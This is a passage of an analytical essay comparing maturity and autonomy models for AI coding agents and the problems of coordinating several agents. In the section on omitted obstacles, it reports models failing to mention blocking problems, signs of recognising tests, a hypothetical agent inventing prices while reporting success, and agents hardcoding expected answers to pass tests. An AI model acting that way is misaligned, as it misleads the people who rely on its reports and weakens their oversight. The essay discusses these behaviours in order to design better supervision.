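Anderson's boldest inference is that Hive, which makes up Level 6, caused the merge rate to double in April. But Hive had been running for only about a week when Anderson wrote the second version. The April figure covers 26 days at 81 merges a day, or roughly 2,100 merges. If March's rate of 40 a day had continued for the 19 days before Hive, those days would account for 760 merges, and the remaining seven would have had to average about 192 a day.

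The paper reports only 20-odd merges that Hive made autonomously, about 2% of the thousand or so extra merges to be explained. Hive may have contributed in other ways, such as by preparing changes that a person then approved, but the paper would need to show several hundred of those for Hive to explain the increase.

The two versions of the paper show that the total grew by 1,734 between 8 April and the end of the later count, or about 96 a day. So the jump came after the first week of April and was quite sudden, which fits the arrival of a new system better than it fits slow learning by the maintainer. But Hive was also absent for more than half of that period, so something else very likely raised the rate before Hive started.

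Anderson could have learned more by switching off one loop at a time. For example, freezing the tuning file for two weeks and comparing the acceptance rate before, during and after would have shown whether the file itself made a difference. With dozens of merges a day, even a short trial would have produced a lot of data.

The claim that nobody can skip a level has a similar problem, because Anderson built the loops in one order and never tried another. The argument that Level 4 depends on Level 3 is convincing because it follows from how such a system works, but the argument that Level 3 depends on Level 2 is less convincing. According to CNCF's account, written instructions removed enough noise to make measurement possible, but a team can record acceptance rates for erratic agents too, though the rates would be lower. Many older codebases also had thorough tests long before anyone wrote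 instructions for an agent. A bank with such a codebase would start with much of Level 3 in place and might need only an afternoon to reach Level 2.

### Outside use of the model

Anderson acknowledges most of these limits. The second version of the paper, from late April, appears to be the latest and still describes a single case with no independent validation. Anderson also acknowledges survivorship bias, since a study of one system that reached the top contains no information about systems that stalled halfway. The software is a dashboard and is neither safety-critical nor especially complex. Anderson says the wider community will have to test whether the approach works for projects with more than one maintainer.

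Others have adopted the model without testing it. Project Bluefin, an operating-system project that runs Hive, has a public dashboard called *Bluefin Operating System Factory* with a panel for the project's level on Anderson's scale. In August 2026 the panel was blank because the dashboard could not reach its data. The dashboard shows that a second team found the scale worth displaying, but not that moving up it improved the team's results. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026), which involves 441 private repositories, is the nearest thing to an outside test of staged models, but it uses a different scale.

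Kang (2026), in *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering*, cites the model only to argue that a level describes the whole codebase and doesn't tell a team how closely to supervise a particular change. Kang imagines a bank whose agents work on both the rules for approving loans and internal logs. A mistake in the loan rules could harm customers and break banking regulations, so Kang would have a person approve the agent's plan before it writes any code. An extra field in a log could go through automatically. Excellent tests would make both changes safer, but the change to the loan rules would still be riskier. Anderson could answer that the model was never meant to assign supervision, though teams will probably use it that way if a high level is supposed to give agents more freedom.

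### A score for the whole organisation

The Software Engineering Institute, which created the original Capability Maturity Model, returned to maturity models in June 2026 with the AI Adoption Maturity Model, developed with the consulting firm Accenture. The new model assesses an organisation, so if the online shop used it, the score would cover the whole business, regardless of what was in the repository.

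According to Verdict, a business news site, the model is meant to help companies and public bodies evaluate what they can already do with AI, find the gaps and plan what to adopt next. SD Times' *The AI Adoption Maturity Model*, a podcast with the institute's Ipek Ozkaya, lists its eight dimensions:

- organisational change
- workforce and culture
- workflow reengineering
- risk and governance
- data engineering
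- operations
- technology ecosystem
- AI lifecycle engineering

The model covers every use of AI, so coding agents are only a small part of it. A company could train its staff well, write careful risk policies and keep its data in good order, and still have hardly any tests in its main repository. Anderson's project had elaborate tests but only one maintainer, so there would be little to assess under workforce and culture. The two models therefore can't replace each other.

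Carnegie Mellon University's launch announcement, *CMU's Software Engineering Institute and Accenture Release New Framework To Help Organizations*, argues for the model by citing findings that 95% of companies report little or no return from their AI efforts and that only 8% have extended AI across the whole business. These figures suggest that companies need help, but they don't validate the model, because they don't compare companies that score high on the eight dimensions with those that score low. To validate it, the institute would have to score a group of organisations and follow them long enough to see whether the higher-scoring ones got better returns.

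## Autonomy set task by task or measured on several scales

In 2025 Jan Bosch and Helena Holmström Olsson, two software engineering researchers in Sweden, published a five-level maturity model for the adoption of AI. In a September 2026 paper with Rick Kazman and Henry Muccini, they argue against this kind of model, writing that a single dimension ends up "concealing more than it reveals".

Bosch and colleagues changed their minds after interviewing 18 senior practitioners in March and April 2026, in fields that included telecoms, defence, cars, aviation, banking and government. One was an architect of driver-assistance systems, who aims for no more than one failure in 100 million hours. Another leads development at a company that plans the work of airline crews, where AI writes 22% of the production code. A third runs a government digital platform where about 94% of staff use generative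 AI every day, under policies that the organisation is still writing. Putting the three on one ladder would mean deciding which is furthest ahead, and it's hard to see how to do that.

### Eight scores for one organisation

The researchers replaced the ladder with a "health check" of eight dimensions, each with five levels. The table shows the two ends of each scale and the scores of the driver-assistance firm and the crew-planning firm. The paper compares the two firms only on the five dimensions that concern the system itself.

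| Dimension | Level 1 | Level 5 | Driver assistance | Crew planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope of agent authority | AI helps with local tasks under direct human control | AI works across systems and organisations | 2 | 2 to 3 |
| Assurance mechanisms | Individual judgement | Checks that adapt to data from live use and look several releases ahead | 3, aiming for 5 | 3 |
| Data trustworthiness | Staff use whatever data they have | The design itself prevents exposure of sensitive data | 4 | 3 |
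| Architectural containment | AI runs throughout the system | The system never trusts the AI, and independent components check it | 3 | 2 |
| Traceability and comprehensibility | Nobody can reconstruct the AI's decisions | Staff can trace every decision and still understand the whole | 3 | 3 |
| Governance | No policies | Policies that change with the evidence and fit the regulations | – | – |
| Human oversight | Staff accept the AI's output without systematic review | People set goals and limits, and the AI works with little supervision | – | – |
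| Workforce capability | Expertise collects in senior staff, with no one to replace them | The organisation keeps renewing its expertise | – | – |

A higher score isn't necessarily better. Level 5 for assurance means excellent checks, while Level 5 for oversight means that people have largely stopped supervising the work. Bosch and colleagues refuse to calculate a total score, which would give a company as much credit for removing a reviewer as for adding a good test.

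The two firms have nearly the same scores, but Level 3 assurance is enough for crew planning and far too little for driver assistance. The crew-planning firm can measure how its schedules turn out. About 10,000 crew members see the results and wonder why they didn't get a particular shift, so the firm hears about bad schedules and can correct them. Developers can't rely on learning from failures to correct a driver-assistance system, because a failure may kill somebody. The system's architect told the researchers that, outside very limited uses, "we don't have trustworthiness at all".

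To capture this difference, Bosch and colleagues add four ways in which organisations come to trust a system:

- Operational trust comes from measuring results in use, as the crew-planning firm does. It works best when results arrive quickly. The firm gets more value from AI when it repairs a disrupted schedule, where the outcome is clear in seconds, than in monthly planning, where it takes weeks.
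- Engineering trust comes from staged tests before release. A consultant on underwater vehicles described what happened when engineers gave a $5 million vehicle more autonomy without repeating those tests. It went off course after the third obstacle, and an emergency stop had to end the run.
- Statistical trust accepts that outputs vary and sets limits on the variation. A defence architect would let agents try 100 times, provided that they reach an acceptable answer fast enough.
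- Containment trust treats the model as unreliable and builds protection around it. The government platform masks personal data so that the model never sees it.

### Does authority match the safeguards?

The paper's main claim, the alignment hypothesis, is that an organisation should give AI only as much authority as four other dimensions can support: assurance, data, containment and human oversight. Too much authority produces "pathological risk", and too little produces "unnecessary friction". The support needed depends on the kind of trust the organisation relies on.

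The paper cites the government platform as an example of risk, because nearly everyone there uses AI while the rules are unfinished. It cites a retail bank as a partial example of friction, because the bank requires a person in the loop for every AI system and restricts its customer assistants to approved sources, even though its AI only makes suggestions.

Bosch and colleagues state that the hypothesis is untested, and the platform shows how hard it would be to test. Unfinished rules are a governance problem, and governance is not one of the four supporting dimensions. The platform scores at or near the top on two of those dimensions, data and containment. Bosch and colleagues also accept that an organisation that relies on containment may tolerate gaps elsewhere. A reader could therefore classify the platform as either dangerously exposed or well aligned. To test the hypothesis, researchers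 would have to specify each organisation's kind of trust, and the scores it needs, before looking at its incident record.

There is also little evidence for the upper levels. None of the 18 practitioners described an organisation that had reached Level 5 for authority, oversight or workforce, so the researchers inferred those levels from where people said they were heading.

The interviews better support the narrower claim that authority varies within a single company. At a firm that modernises old software, agents work out on their own how a legacy system functions, but people keep the important architectural decisions. At the driver-assistance firm, AI has little authority over overall system design but a growing amount over small modules. Assigning either firm a single level would misdescribe part of its work.

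### Osmani's two axes and six levels

The engineer Addy Osmani reached a similar view from practice in July 2026, but he uses two scales instead of the eight used by Bosch and colleagues. In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, Osmani (2026) argues that almost every debate about autonomy conflates how far a person lets one agent go with how skilled the person is at coordinating many. He measures the first on an "agency" scale, which runs from an agent that suggests actions to one that pursues a goal by itself and returns with evidence. He measures the second on an "orchestration" scale, which runs from one agent to a system that turns a backlog into continuous work and calls a person only when something fails.

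Nadia runs six agents and reads every change, while Tom runs one and reads none of its changes. Tom is further along on the agency axis and Nadia on the orchestration axis, so there is no need to rank them overall.

But Osmani combines both axes into six levels, which he calls "a single steady climb". Levels 0 to 3 describe one agent with growing freedom. At Level 0 it suggests changes, at Level 1 it acts with permission, at Level 2 it completes a bounded task, and at Level 3 it works towards a measurable goal until it meets a stopping condition. Level 4 is several agents in parallel, and Level 5 is a manager agent that assigns the work. On this scale, Nadia is at Level 4 and Tom is at Level 2 or 3, so she is ahead of him, as she was on Yegge's list.

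Osmani argues that a position on the ladder captures both axes because orchestration starts only near the top. That would hold if everyone gave one agent a great deal of freedom before adding more agents. But he tells developers to "move up one axis at a time", and suggests that someone with a single supervised agent could next run several that mostly read and explore the code. This is sensible, because agents that don't edit can't overwrite each other's work. Yet by his own labels, this step takes the developer from Level 1 to Level 4, although the agents have less freedom than the one at Level 3.

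The six levels are therefore inconsistent with the axes if they measure progress. They make more sense as options to choose from for each task. Osmani expects an engineer to use several of them in a day, and he wants the choice to depend on how well the team can verify the work. A change to a payment system that has strong tests and is easy to reverse can justify more autonomy than an automated documentation job with no agreed source of truth.

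Hasan and colleagues do the same in their academic model, which defines five levels of autonomy from four kinds of authority. This works as long as the four rise together, but an agent with a lot of one kind of authority and little of another would be hard to place.

Osmani cites usage data from Anthropic, the maker of Claude, which suggests that such mixtures are common. Across about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, people made around 70% of the planning decisions, while Claude did around 80% of the execution. In an earlier Anthropic study, experienced users were more likely than new ones to let actions through automatically, but also more likely to interrupt. This suggests that trust is not a single quantity, since more of it should then have led to fewer interruptions.

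### Easy to check, easy to undo

*How much can you delegate to agents?* is a July 2026 guide by Jina Yoon for PostHog, which sells agents and other tools to software teams. It sets a level of autonomy for each task instead of ranking developers and companies overall. The level depends on whether the agent's work is easy to check and whether a mistake is easy to undo.

| | Cheap to undo | Costly to undo |
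|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | Level 3: the agent works by itself | Level 2: the agent does the work, and a safety check guards the merge |
| Hard to check | Level 1: a person reviews the work and owns every merge | Level 0: the agent only assists |

Suppose the online shop has three jobs to do. The first is to correct a misspelt word on the delivery page. The shop can check the fix at a glance or with a spelling checker and undo it in a minute, so the job belongs at Level 3.

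The second is a database migration, which moves the shop's order records into a new layout. The developers can check it by comparing the number and value of orders before and after. Undoing it is harder, because new orders arrive as soon as the shop goes live, and restoring yesterday's copy would lose them. This is a Level 2 task. An agent can write the migration and rehearse it on a copy, but a safeguard has to keep the agent from changing the real records directly.

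In a similar case at PostHog, an engineer had an agent rewrite the program that interprets the company's database queries. He barely read the code because he could check its answers automatically. But every query at PostHog passes through that program, so the new version first ran in the background and then took over in steps.

A different migration, such as merging the shop's duplicate customer accounts, could belong at Level 0 because no test could determine whether two J. Smiths at one address are the same person. PostHog's example of Level 0 work is a change to an assumption that affected all its feature flags, the switches that turn parts of a product on and off for particular customers. A text search could not find every place affected. The engineer made the central change by hand and gave agents the safer job of carrying it over to the company's software for other programming languages.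 Splitting a task this way lets one project use two levels.

The third job is a redesign of the catalogue page. Tests can confirm that the buttons work but not that the page looks good, and the shop can easily restore the old design. The job is therefore Level 1, where an agent produces drafts and a person judges them.

The redesign also shows a problem with the rule. PostHog considers such work easy to undo because the code stays in draft until a person approves it. By that reasoning, the migration is also easy to undo while it is a draft. The rule is meant to help people decide how much supervision a task needs, so they can't assume that supervision when they estimate the damage. The shop should consider what damage a mistake would do if the change were already live. A confusing new catalogue page would take minutes to reverse, but the shop wouldn't recover the sales it had lost in the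 meantime.

PostHog also says that the answer has "nothing to do with the model", which goes too far. A more reliable agent makes fewer mistakes that people have to undo. In the same guide, PostHog expects that better models will be able to check more of the work that now requires human judgement, which would move tasks to a higher level under its own rule.

PostHog is more cautious in practice than the name of its top level, "self-driving mode", suggests. Its *Self-driving FAQ* tells customers that the self-driving product sticks to maintenance, fixes and optimisation, and that "nothing merges itself".

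Osmani treats the number of agents as a separate axis, but PostHog advises in a footnote to its guide that if a team gets autonomy right for each task, "scale takes care of itself". This is doubtful even for simple tasks. If agents merge ten small changes in an hour and the third turns out to be wrong, the seven later changes may already depend on it, making it harder to undo than it would have been by itself.

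### The user's role as a design decision

Both guides rely on an argument made a year earlier by Feng and colleagues, whose five levels are roles for the user. They argued that the level of autonomy is a design decision, because developers can make a very capable agent stop and ask before each action, or let a weak one run alone on a simple job.

The roles differ in the controls they need. A collaborator can take over the agent's work at any moment, while a consultant may only be able to pause it and ask for changes. An approver hears from the agent only at certain points, and an observer can only watch. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts these roles to sort an organisation's agents by risk, with stricter controls for the higher levels.

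Feng and colleagues also allow the user to be another agent. For example, an orchestrator might approve the work of a dozen coding agents while a person only observes the orchestrator. Such a system has two levels of autonomy, and a team that reports only one leaves out either the person's role or most of the work.

A design can't guarantee that people will perform their assigned role, though. Osmani warns of "approval fatigue", when a developer has seen so many requests that they all look alike. An approver who accepts everything without reading it has no more influence than an observer. Detecting this would require measuring behaviour, for example by planting a few bad requests and counting how many are approved.

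### When the agent leaves something out

*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to classify agents, describes the approver as someone the agent needs only when it meets an obstacle it can't resolve. This saves the approver a lot of time, but it works only if the agent reports the obstacle.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in November 2026. In two tests, they failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra did, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI substantially reduced these omissions by adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent.

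*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through OpenAI's safety overview, which reports that the models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. The overview also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, so its behaviour in the tests may be a poor guide to how often it leaves things out in ordinary work.

The finding matters for every scheme in which people stop reading the code. Suppose the shop asks an agent to import a supplier's price list, and the file is missing. The agent invents a few sample prices so that the import will run, the tests pass, and the agent reports in its summary that the import works. A developer would probably notice the sample prices when reading the changes, but one who reads only the summary would put them in the shop.

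Newer models can therefore program better and still need closer supervision in this respect. The improvement from added instructions also shows that the harness affects how honest a report is. A team that runs the same model in its own harness doesn't automatically get the instructions OpenAI wrote for Codex.

Osmani calls the underlying mistake "summary substitution". He recommends demanding the evidence a reviewer would want for any change, including the list of edits, test results, logs and known gaps. This helps, but an agent can also produce misleading evidence. One practitioner interviewed by Bosch and colleagues checks whether agents are "cheating" by writing the expected answers into the code so that the tests pass. Another, a telecoms architect, wants one AI system to write the code and a separate one to write the safeguards, for the same reason that programmers shouldn't be the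 only testers of their own work.

PostHog's first question should therefore be stricter. Work is easy to check only if somebody can check it without relying on the agent's account. The price import would pass if the developers compared the shop's prices with the supplier's website, and fail if their only evidence was the agent's own summary and tests.

### One number or eight

People who prefer ladders have a good practical objection. The health check has eight dimensions with five levels each, which makes 390,625 possible profiles. Bosch and colleagues don't recommend a target profile, and say the right one depends on the industry, the risks and the organisation's aims. A manager whose company scores a 2, three 3s and a 4 on the system dimensions still has to work out what to do next.

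A single ladder of levels is much easier to act on. A developer who learns that reading all the code is Shapiro's Level 3 can see what Level 4 would involve. Osmani grants that Yegge's ladder is a good reference for anyone who wants a single number, and Bosch and colleagues concede that single-scale models have lasted largely because executives find them easier to understand.

A ladder of autonomy levels is easy to use, but it only points towards more autonomy, which would be the wrong choice for the shop's duplicate customer accounts. A team can answer PostHog's two questions almost as quickly, and the answers can give it a reason to hold back. The questions don't cover staff, policies or data, however, so a company that wants to know whether it is ready for agents in general would still need something closer to the longer list.

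## Why coordinating several agents may be a different kind of problem

PostHog advises teams not to worry about the number of agents once they have set the right level of autonomy for each task, but Anderson thinks the number matters a great deal. In the AI Codebase Maturity Model, Levels 1 to 5 make a single agent more effective, while Level 6 runs several agents as one system. Anderson compares this last step to going from one server to a distributed system, in which networked computers share a job, and writes that "the problems change in kind, not just in degree".

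A program on one server has one copy of its data, and it stops when the server fails. In a distributed system, one machine can fail while the rest keep running, and two machines can change the same record at the same time. Faster machines prevent neither problem. Similarly, a better model makes one agent more likely to repair the shop's paging bug correctly. If two agents work on the bug without knowing about each other, better models make two correct repairs more likely, but the shop still has to discard one. An O'Reilly article uses the term "prompting fallacy" for the belief that better prompts or models alone can fix such failures.

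Anderson lists six problems that are new at Level 6:

- keeping a reliable schedule
- preventing duplicated work
- deciding which agent works on what
- matching the pace to the amount of work
- keeping the agents running
- knowing when a decision needs a person

Hive, Anderson's multi-agent system, has an answer to each of them.

### Dividing the work

An orchestrator first has to split the job into pieces that agents can finish separately. This quickly gets harder as the number of agents grows, because any two agents could make incompatible changes, and n agents form n(n−1)/2 pairs. Going from 5 agents to 16, for example, raises the number of pairs from 10 to 120.

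Having 16 agents communicate only with a manager reduces the lines of communication from 120 to 16. But any two agents can still write code that conflicts, because all their changes go into the same program.

The safest pieces of work to give separate agents are those that have little to do with each other. *Devin can now Manage Devins* (2026), an announcement from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, suggests giving each agent one page of an application to test, or one service to check for security problems. The shop could divide its pages in the same way. It would have more trouble splitting a discount scheme between an agent that changes how the shop stores prices and another that displays them, because neither can finish without knowing what the other has decided.

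Dividing work is also expensive. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* reports that several agents typically used 3 to 10 times as many tokens, the units of text that providers charge for, as one agent on an equivalent task. The extra tokens came from repeating the same background to every agent, sending messages between agents, and writing summaries at each handoff. A team that compares one agent with five may therefore be giving the five a larger budget. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* by holding the computing budget constant.

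### Two agents on the same bug

Osmani, in *The Code Agent Orchestra*, warns that without shared task lists and a way to handle dependencies, each extra agent makes the work harder. Hive keeps its work ledger in Beads, an issue tracker that Yegge wrote for agents. Before starting work, an agent looks up the open tasks and puts its name on one that no other agent has claimed. It records the result when it finishes, so a person can later see which agent did what.

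Two agents can still claim the same task if they check the ledger at the same moment. Both see that nobody has claimed the paging bug, and both claim it. Databases have long been able to prevent this by making checking and claiming a single step, so that the second claim fails. A ledger without this protection makes duplicates rarer but can't rule them out.

A ledger also doesn't prevent duplicate work when two tasks describe the same bug in different words. One customer might complain that page two skips a product, and another that a lamp has vanished from the shop. Two agents can each claim one of these tasks, follow the rules and fix the same bug.

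Conflicts that nobody notices seem more dangerous than duplicate work, which Anderson calls the most dangerous failure at Level 6 because it produces conflicting pull requests. Duplicates waste money, but a team can usually see that two pull requests address the same fault and close one.

### Conflicts that merge cleanly

Git, the version-control program that most teams use, compares changes as text. If two agents rewrite the same line differently, Git reports a textual conflict, and someone has to choose between the versions. Git can't detect a behavioural conflict, in which two changes merge cleanly but stop each other from working.

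Suppose the shop has a function that returns a product's price in pounds. One agent changes it to return pence, to avoid rounding errors, and corrects every page that uses it. Meanwhile a second agent, in its own worktree, builds a discount page that calls the function and treats the result as pounds. Both agents' tests pass. The changes are in different files, so Git merges them, and the discount page lists a £20 lamp at £2,000. Gradient Institute (2025) makes the general point that agents that are each safe alone may not be safe together.

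The chance of a clash rises quickly with the number of changes. If a program has 100 modules, for example, and each change falls on one of them at random, two changes will land in the same module 1% of the time. With ten changes, the chance that at least two share a module is 37%, and with 16 it is 72%. In real programs a few busy files attract much of the work, which raises the odds, but two changes to one module often cause no trouble. The calculation also leaves out the pence problem, because those changes were in different modules.

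A merge queue offers some protection against both kinds of conflict. It takes changes one at a time, combines each with everything already merged, and runs the tests on the result. The discount page would then run with the new pence function, and a test that checked the displayed price would fail.

The queue can become a bottleneck, though. If the tests take 15 minutes and run on one change at a time, the queue can merge at most 96 changes a day. Anderson's dashboard averaged 81 a day in April. A busier project has to test several changes together and, when a batch fails, work out which change caused the failure.

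*AECP* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system designed to catch such conflicts earlier. An agent that is writing a module first declares how other modules can use it. The harness turns the declaration into placeholder code so that other agents can start work before the module exists. It rejects the finished module if the code doesn't match the declaration. If the declaration changes, agents that depend on it can't complete their tasks until they have read the new version.

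This addresses a real problem, since Xue and colleagues estimate that 22.2% of the tokens in a message-based team went on rework after incompatible decisions between modules, and another 26.8% on repeated exploration of the code. But the automatic check compares things like names, arguments and types of value. Prices in pounds and pence are both numbers, so the check would probably miss a change from one to the other. The system would help only if the first agent also included the change of unit in its declaration.

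### Memory and restarts

Hive's agents can lose their memory of a job when a session crashes, reaches a usage limit or moves to a different coding tool. The ledger shows a replacement agent which tasks are open and who claimed them, but it includes the reasons behind the work only if the agents write them down. If an agent spent an hour tracing a bug to a database setting but recorded only that the repair was in progress, its successor would have to trace the bug again.

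Somebody also has to keep the sessions running. At Level 5, Anderson relied on the coding agents' built-in looping features and would wake to find that every agent had been idle for hours. A session might have stopped to ask for permission or reached a usage limit, or its loop might have ended without warning.

Hive uses ordinary Linux programs for this job. They run each agent in a separate terminal session and look for crashes every 10 seconds. Every 20 minutes, they check whether each agent has recently updated a file that shows it is still working, and they restart any agent that hasn't. If several restarts fail, Hive stops restarting the agent and alerts a person.

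### Setting the pace

Hive's governor sets how often each agent works. Every five minutes it counts the open issues and pull requests and picks one of four modes.

| Mode | Open items | Scanner | Reviewer | Architect | Outreach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surge | More than 20 | Every 10 minutes | Every 10 minutes | Paused | Paused |
| Busy | 11 to 20 | Every 15 minutes | Every 15 minutes | Paused | Paused |
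| Quiet | 3 to 10 | Every 15 minutes | Every 30 minutes | Every hour | Every 2 hours |
| Idle | 0 to 2 | Every 30 minutes | Every hour | Every 30 minutes | Every 30 minutes |

People choose the thresholds, which can differ widely between projects. Project Bluefin sets its own at 20, 50 and 80 items, so a backlog of 25 counts only as busy there but as a surge in Anderson's project.

The modes set priorities as well as pace. The architect, which works on the structure of the code, stops whenever more than ten items are open. In a project that always has more than ten, it would never run. The code could then get messier and repairs could take longer, which might keep the backlog above ten.

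In the Latent Space podcast *The Age of Async Agents*, Cognition co-founder Walden Yan says the company built products with agents that merged everything automatically. With the best models of December 2025, this worked for about two weeks before the code decayed. By then, changing the colour of a button could mean finding ten slightly different versions of the button.

A project may need only a few agents. For example, Anderson's dashboard closed 150 issues a day in April, and Hive's median repair took about 20 minutes. At that rate, 150 repairs would take 50 hours, which requires at least 2.1 agents working around the clock. A real team would want more, because issues arrive in bursts and some repairs fail. Hive closed about 36 issues in its first week, or about 12 hours of work at the same rate, so one agent could have handled them.

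Besides volume, Anderson uses several agents because a single agent that has to scan, repair, review and merge keeps switching between jobs and, in Anderson's experience, does each of them worse. That would justify separate roles even when volume is low, but the paper doesn't measure the difference.

### When to call a person

After three failed attempts at an issue, Hive sets it aside and notifies the operator. Without this limit, Anderson says, the system would retry an impossible repair every 15 minutes forever. The operator can also mark risky parts of the code where a person must review every change.

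A limit on failures doesn't help when an agent succeeds at the wrong thing. The agent that switched the shop to pence never failed a test, so it would never have reached the limit. It needed to recognise that its decision affected other people's work. jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), a report of a session with Yan, lists knowing when to involve a person among the skills agents still lacked. Devin partly compensates for this by stating its confidence in a plan, so the user knows how closely to watch.

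More agents also mean more interruptions. Suppose each agent needs help once every two hours. A person with one agent can do other work between requests, but a person with 16 gets a request every seven and a half minutes on average. In *Genie Lessons*, the programmer Kent Beck argues that swarms of agents often shift the burden of coordination onto the engineer.

### Hive's first week

In its first week, Hive managed six repositories. It closed at least 36 issues and merged at least 20 pull requests by itself, and Anderson reports that none of its fixes caused an incident in production. The problems it fixed included failing tests, accessibility problems, broken links and documentation errors.

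Anderson takes the clean record as validation of the tests and other safeguards from the lower levels, but 20 merges are too few to show that the safeguards work. If each merge had a 14% chance of causing an incident, 20 merges would still produce no incidents about 5% of the time. By the usual statistical standard, the record is compatible with a true incident rate of up to about 14%, or 11 incidents a day at April's pace. Hive would need about 300 merges without an incident to lower that limit to 1%. Some faults also take longer than a week to appear, and Anderson agrees that a week is too short to judge long-term behaviour.

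The break before Level 6 is also less sharp than the comparison with servers suggests. Anderson's Level 4 dashboard ran concurrent agents in separate worktrees, and its queue allowed only two sessions at once to keep them from interfering with each other. Orchestrating several agents across repositories is already a typical practice at Level 5.

Four of the six problems can also arise with one agent, since a single agent working overnight can crash, miss its schedule, fall behind or need a decision from a person. These problems come from leaving agents unattended, which is the other change at Level 6. Only preventing duplicated work and deciding which agent does what require a second agent. Conflicts between agents' changes would too, though they aren't on the list. Anderson's argument for a difference in kind is therefore strong for duplicates and conflicts but weak for the rest.

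### Cognition's case against several agents

Yan's June 2025 post "Don't Build Multi-Agents" raises an objection that better scheduling wouldn't remove. An agent makes many small decisions, about style, unusual cases or which existing code to use, and it may never mention them. Agents that can't see each other's decisions will make incompatible ones. *Context Engineering* (Antonelli, 2025) quotes the post's comparison with people, that even the smartest person can't do a job well without knowing its context.

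Yan's example is a copy of Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird flies between green pipes. One agent builds the background and another makes the bird. Even if both follow their instructions, the first might produce scenery that looks like a Mario game, and the second a bird that looks as if it belongs in another game.

Floyd notes in *Your Multi-Agent System Is an Org Chart* that showing both agents the whole task also fails, though less visibly. The agents start with the same information, but neither can see what the other decides along the way. According to jxnl.co, the results can differ in style, call the same service in different ways or duplicate code.

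Yan therefore preferred agents that work one after another, each with a full record of what came before. This is slower, and on long jobs the record outgrows the context window, so Cognition trained a separate model to shorten it while keeping the important details. Yan accepted helper agents that only read, such as one that searches for a file and reports back. Even these can return contradictory answers, which the main agent has to sort out.

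Yan and Anderson disagree about what would solve the problem. Anderson describes the difficulties of Level 6 as "infrastructure problems, not intelligence problems". Yan told the session that good collaboration "requires being very intelligent", because an engineer has to keep track of what a colleague already knows and what they still need to hear. If Yan is right, better models should make coordination easier even with the same infrastructure.

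### What Cognition changed

On 22 April 2026, Cognition (2026) announced that conditions had changed and that Devin now used several agents in "a few specific flows". According to the summary in ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026), the main lesson of Yan's new post, "Multi-Agents: What's Actually Working", was to keep changes to the code in a single thread and use additional agents for their intelligence.

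One use is code review, in which a second agent checks each of Devin's pull requests without seeing the history behind it. It finds two bugs per pull request on average, about 58% of them severe. The first agent, which knows what the user asked for, then decides which findings to act on. Withholding the history departs from the 2025 advice to share everything. Cognition says models reason less well when given a long history, so a reviewer does better without it.

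The arrangement is still consistent with the worry about conflicting decisions, because the reviewer doesn't write code. The figures are good evidence that a second look is worthwhile, but they don't show whether a reviewer with the full history would have found fewer bugs.

Devin can also act as a manager that divides a large job among other Devins. Each one gets its own virtual machine, a simulated computer that the others can't disturb, and the manager follows their progress and resolves conflicts. Because the agents edit code in parallel, this fits the rule about a single thread only if the rule is read loosely. One job Cognition suggests is replacing one icon library with another throughout a program, with an agent for each independent part. Each part then has a single writer, and the manager has to choose parts that don't depend on each other's decisions.

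Cognition still rejects networks of agents that negotiate with each other, which it calls "mostly a distraction", according to ZenML. The company had given Devin a tool for messaging any other Devin, and a speaker on Latent Space called the result "a really chaotic world". The host noted that Cursor, the maker of a code editor, had also ended up with a hierarchy of planners directing workers.

One problem that Cognition considers unsolved is how an agent should pass on a discovery that changes what the others should do. In the shop, the agent that chose pence had this kind of information for the agent building the discount page.

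Cognition's position has therefore changed less than the titles of the two posts suggest. Better models did contribute to the change. According to the podcast, they are now willing to tell users that they are wrong, which two agents would need to do to settle a disagreement. But the manager arrangement is reliable largely because it keeps the agents apart, so its success is only weak evidence that they have learned to collaborate.

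### How far the old tools go

A third view is that the tools open-source projects use already solve most of the coordination problem for agents too. These projects have long used branches, issue trackers, tests and code review to combine the work of people who have never met. Hive is some evidence for this view, since its main parts are a database, timers, a restart program and a merge queue.

Cognition's *Agentic MapReduce* (2026) borrows directly from distributed systems. MapReduce is a method, about two decades old, for splitting a calculation among many computers and combining the results. In Cognition's version, the work has four stages:

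1. An agent studies the repository and writes search patterns for the relevant code.
2. An ordinary program runs the patterns over every file and sorts the matches into batches.
3. Separate agents examine the batches in parallel.
4. Another agent removes duplicates and combines the findings.

The method uses agents only where the work needs judgement. Because the list of batches is finite, the search ends when every batch is done, whereas a single agent stops when it judges the search complete. In Cognition's test on known security flaws, the method found 72% of them at about $90 a run, while the next-best scanner found 68% at about $132. A file that matches no pattern never reaches an agent. Cognition says it accepts this trade-off deliberately because people can read and test the patterns. Security scanning is also easy to coordinate because the agents mostly produce reports, which can't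 break each other.

Rickard's *Rebuilding Cognition's Agentic MapReduce* adapts the method to other work, including coding. Each agent starts with its own folders and Git branch, and a final agent reads the branches and merges whatever is compatible. Version control separates and preserves the agents' work, but the final agent still has to judge what is compatible.

A distributed database can define a conflict exactly, for example as two simultaneous changes to one record, but whether two changes to a program conflict depends on what the program is supposed to do. The old tools therefore work almost unchanged for claims, restarts and queues, but they catch behavioural conflicts only as well as the tests do. Even if a ledger, separate worktrees and a merge queue had all worked perfectly during the shop's switch to pence, the lamp would still have appeared at £2,000 unless a test had checked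 the price on the discount page.

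## Experiments comparing one agent with several

Yan and Anderson both base their arguments on systems they helped build. Since late 2025, several research groups have compared one agent with a team of agents on the same programming work. The comparison is fair only if both have similar resources, because a team usually uses more.

Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of fixing any given bug, and tests reliably identify correct fixes. If two agents work on the same bug independently, at least one succeeds 75% of the time. One agent making two independent attempts does equally well, so a pair gains from teamwork only if it succeeds more than 75% of the time.

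### Equal cost or equal time

*CodeTeam* (2026) presents a team of agents that writes whole repositories. Each attempt took about 30 hours of machine time, compared with 7 for an older system called CodeS. When the researchers gave the other systems as much time as the team, its lead narrowed: the team passed 48.3% of the tests and a single agent passed 45.8%. None of the systems completed a whole repository in 520 attempts.

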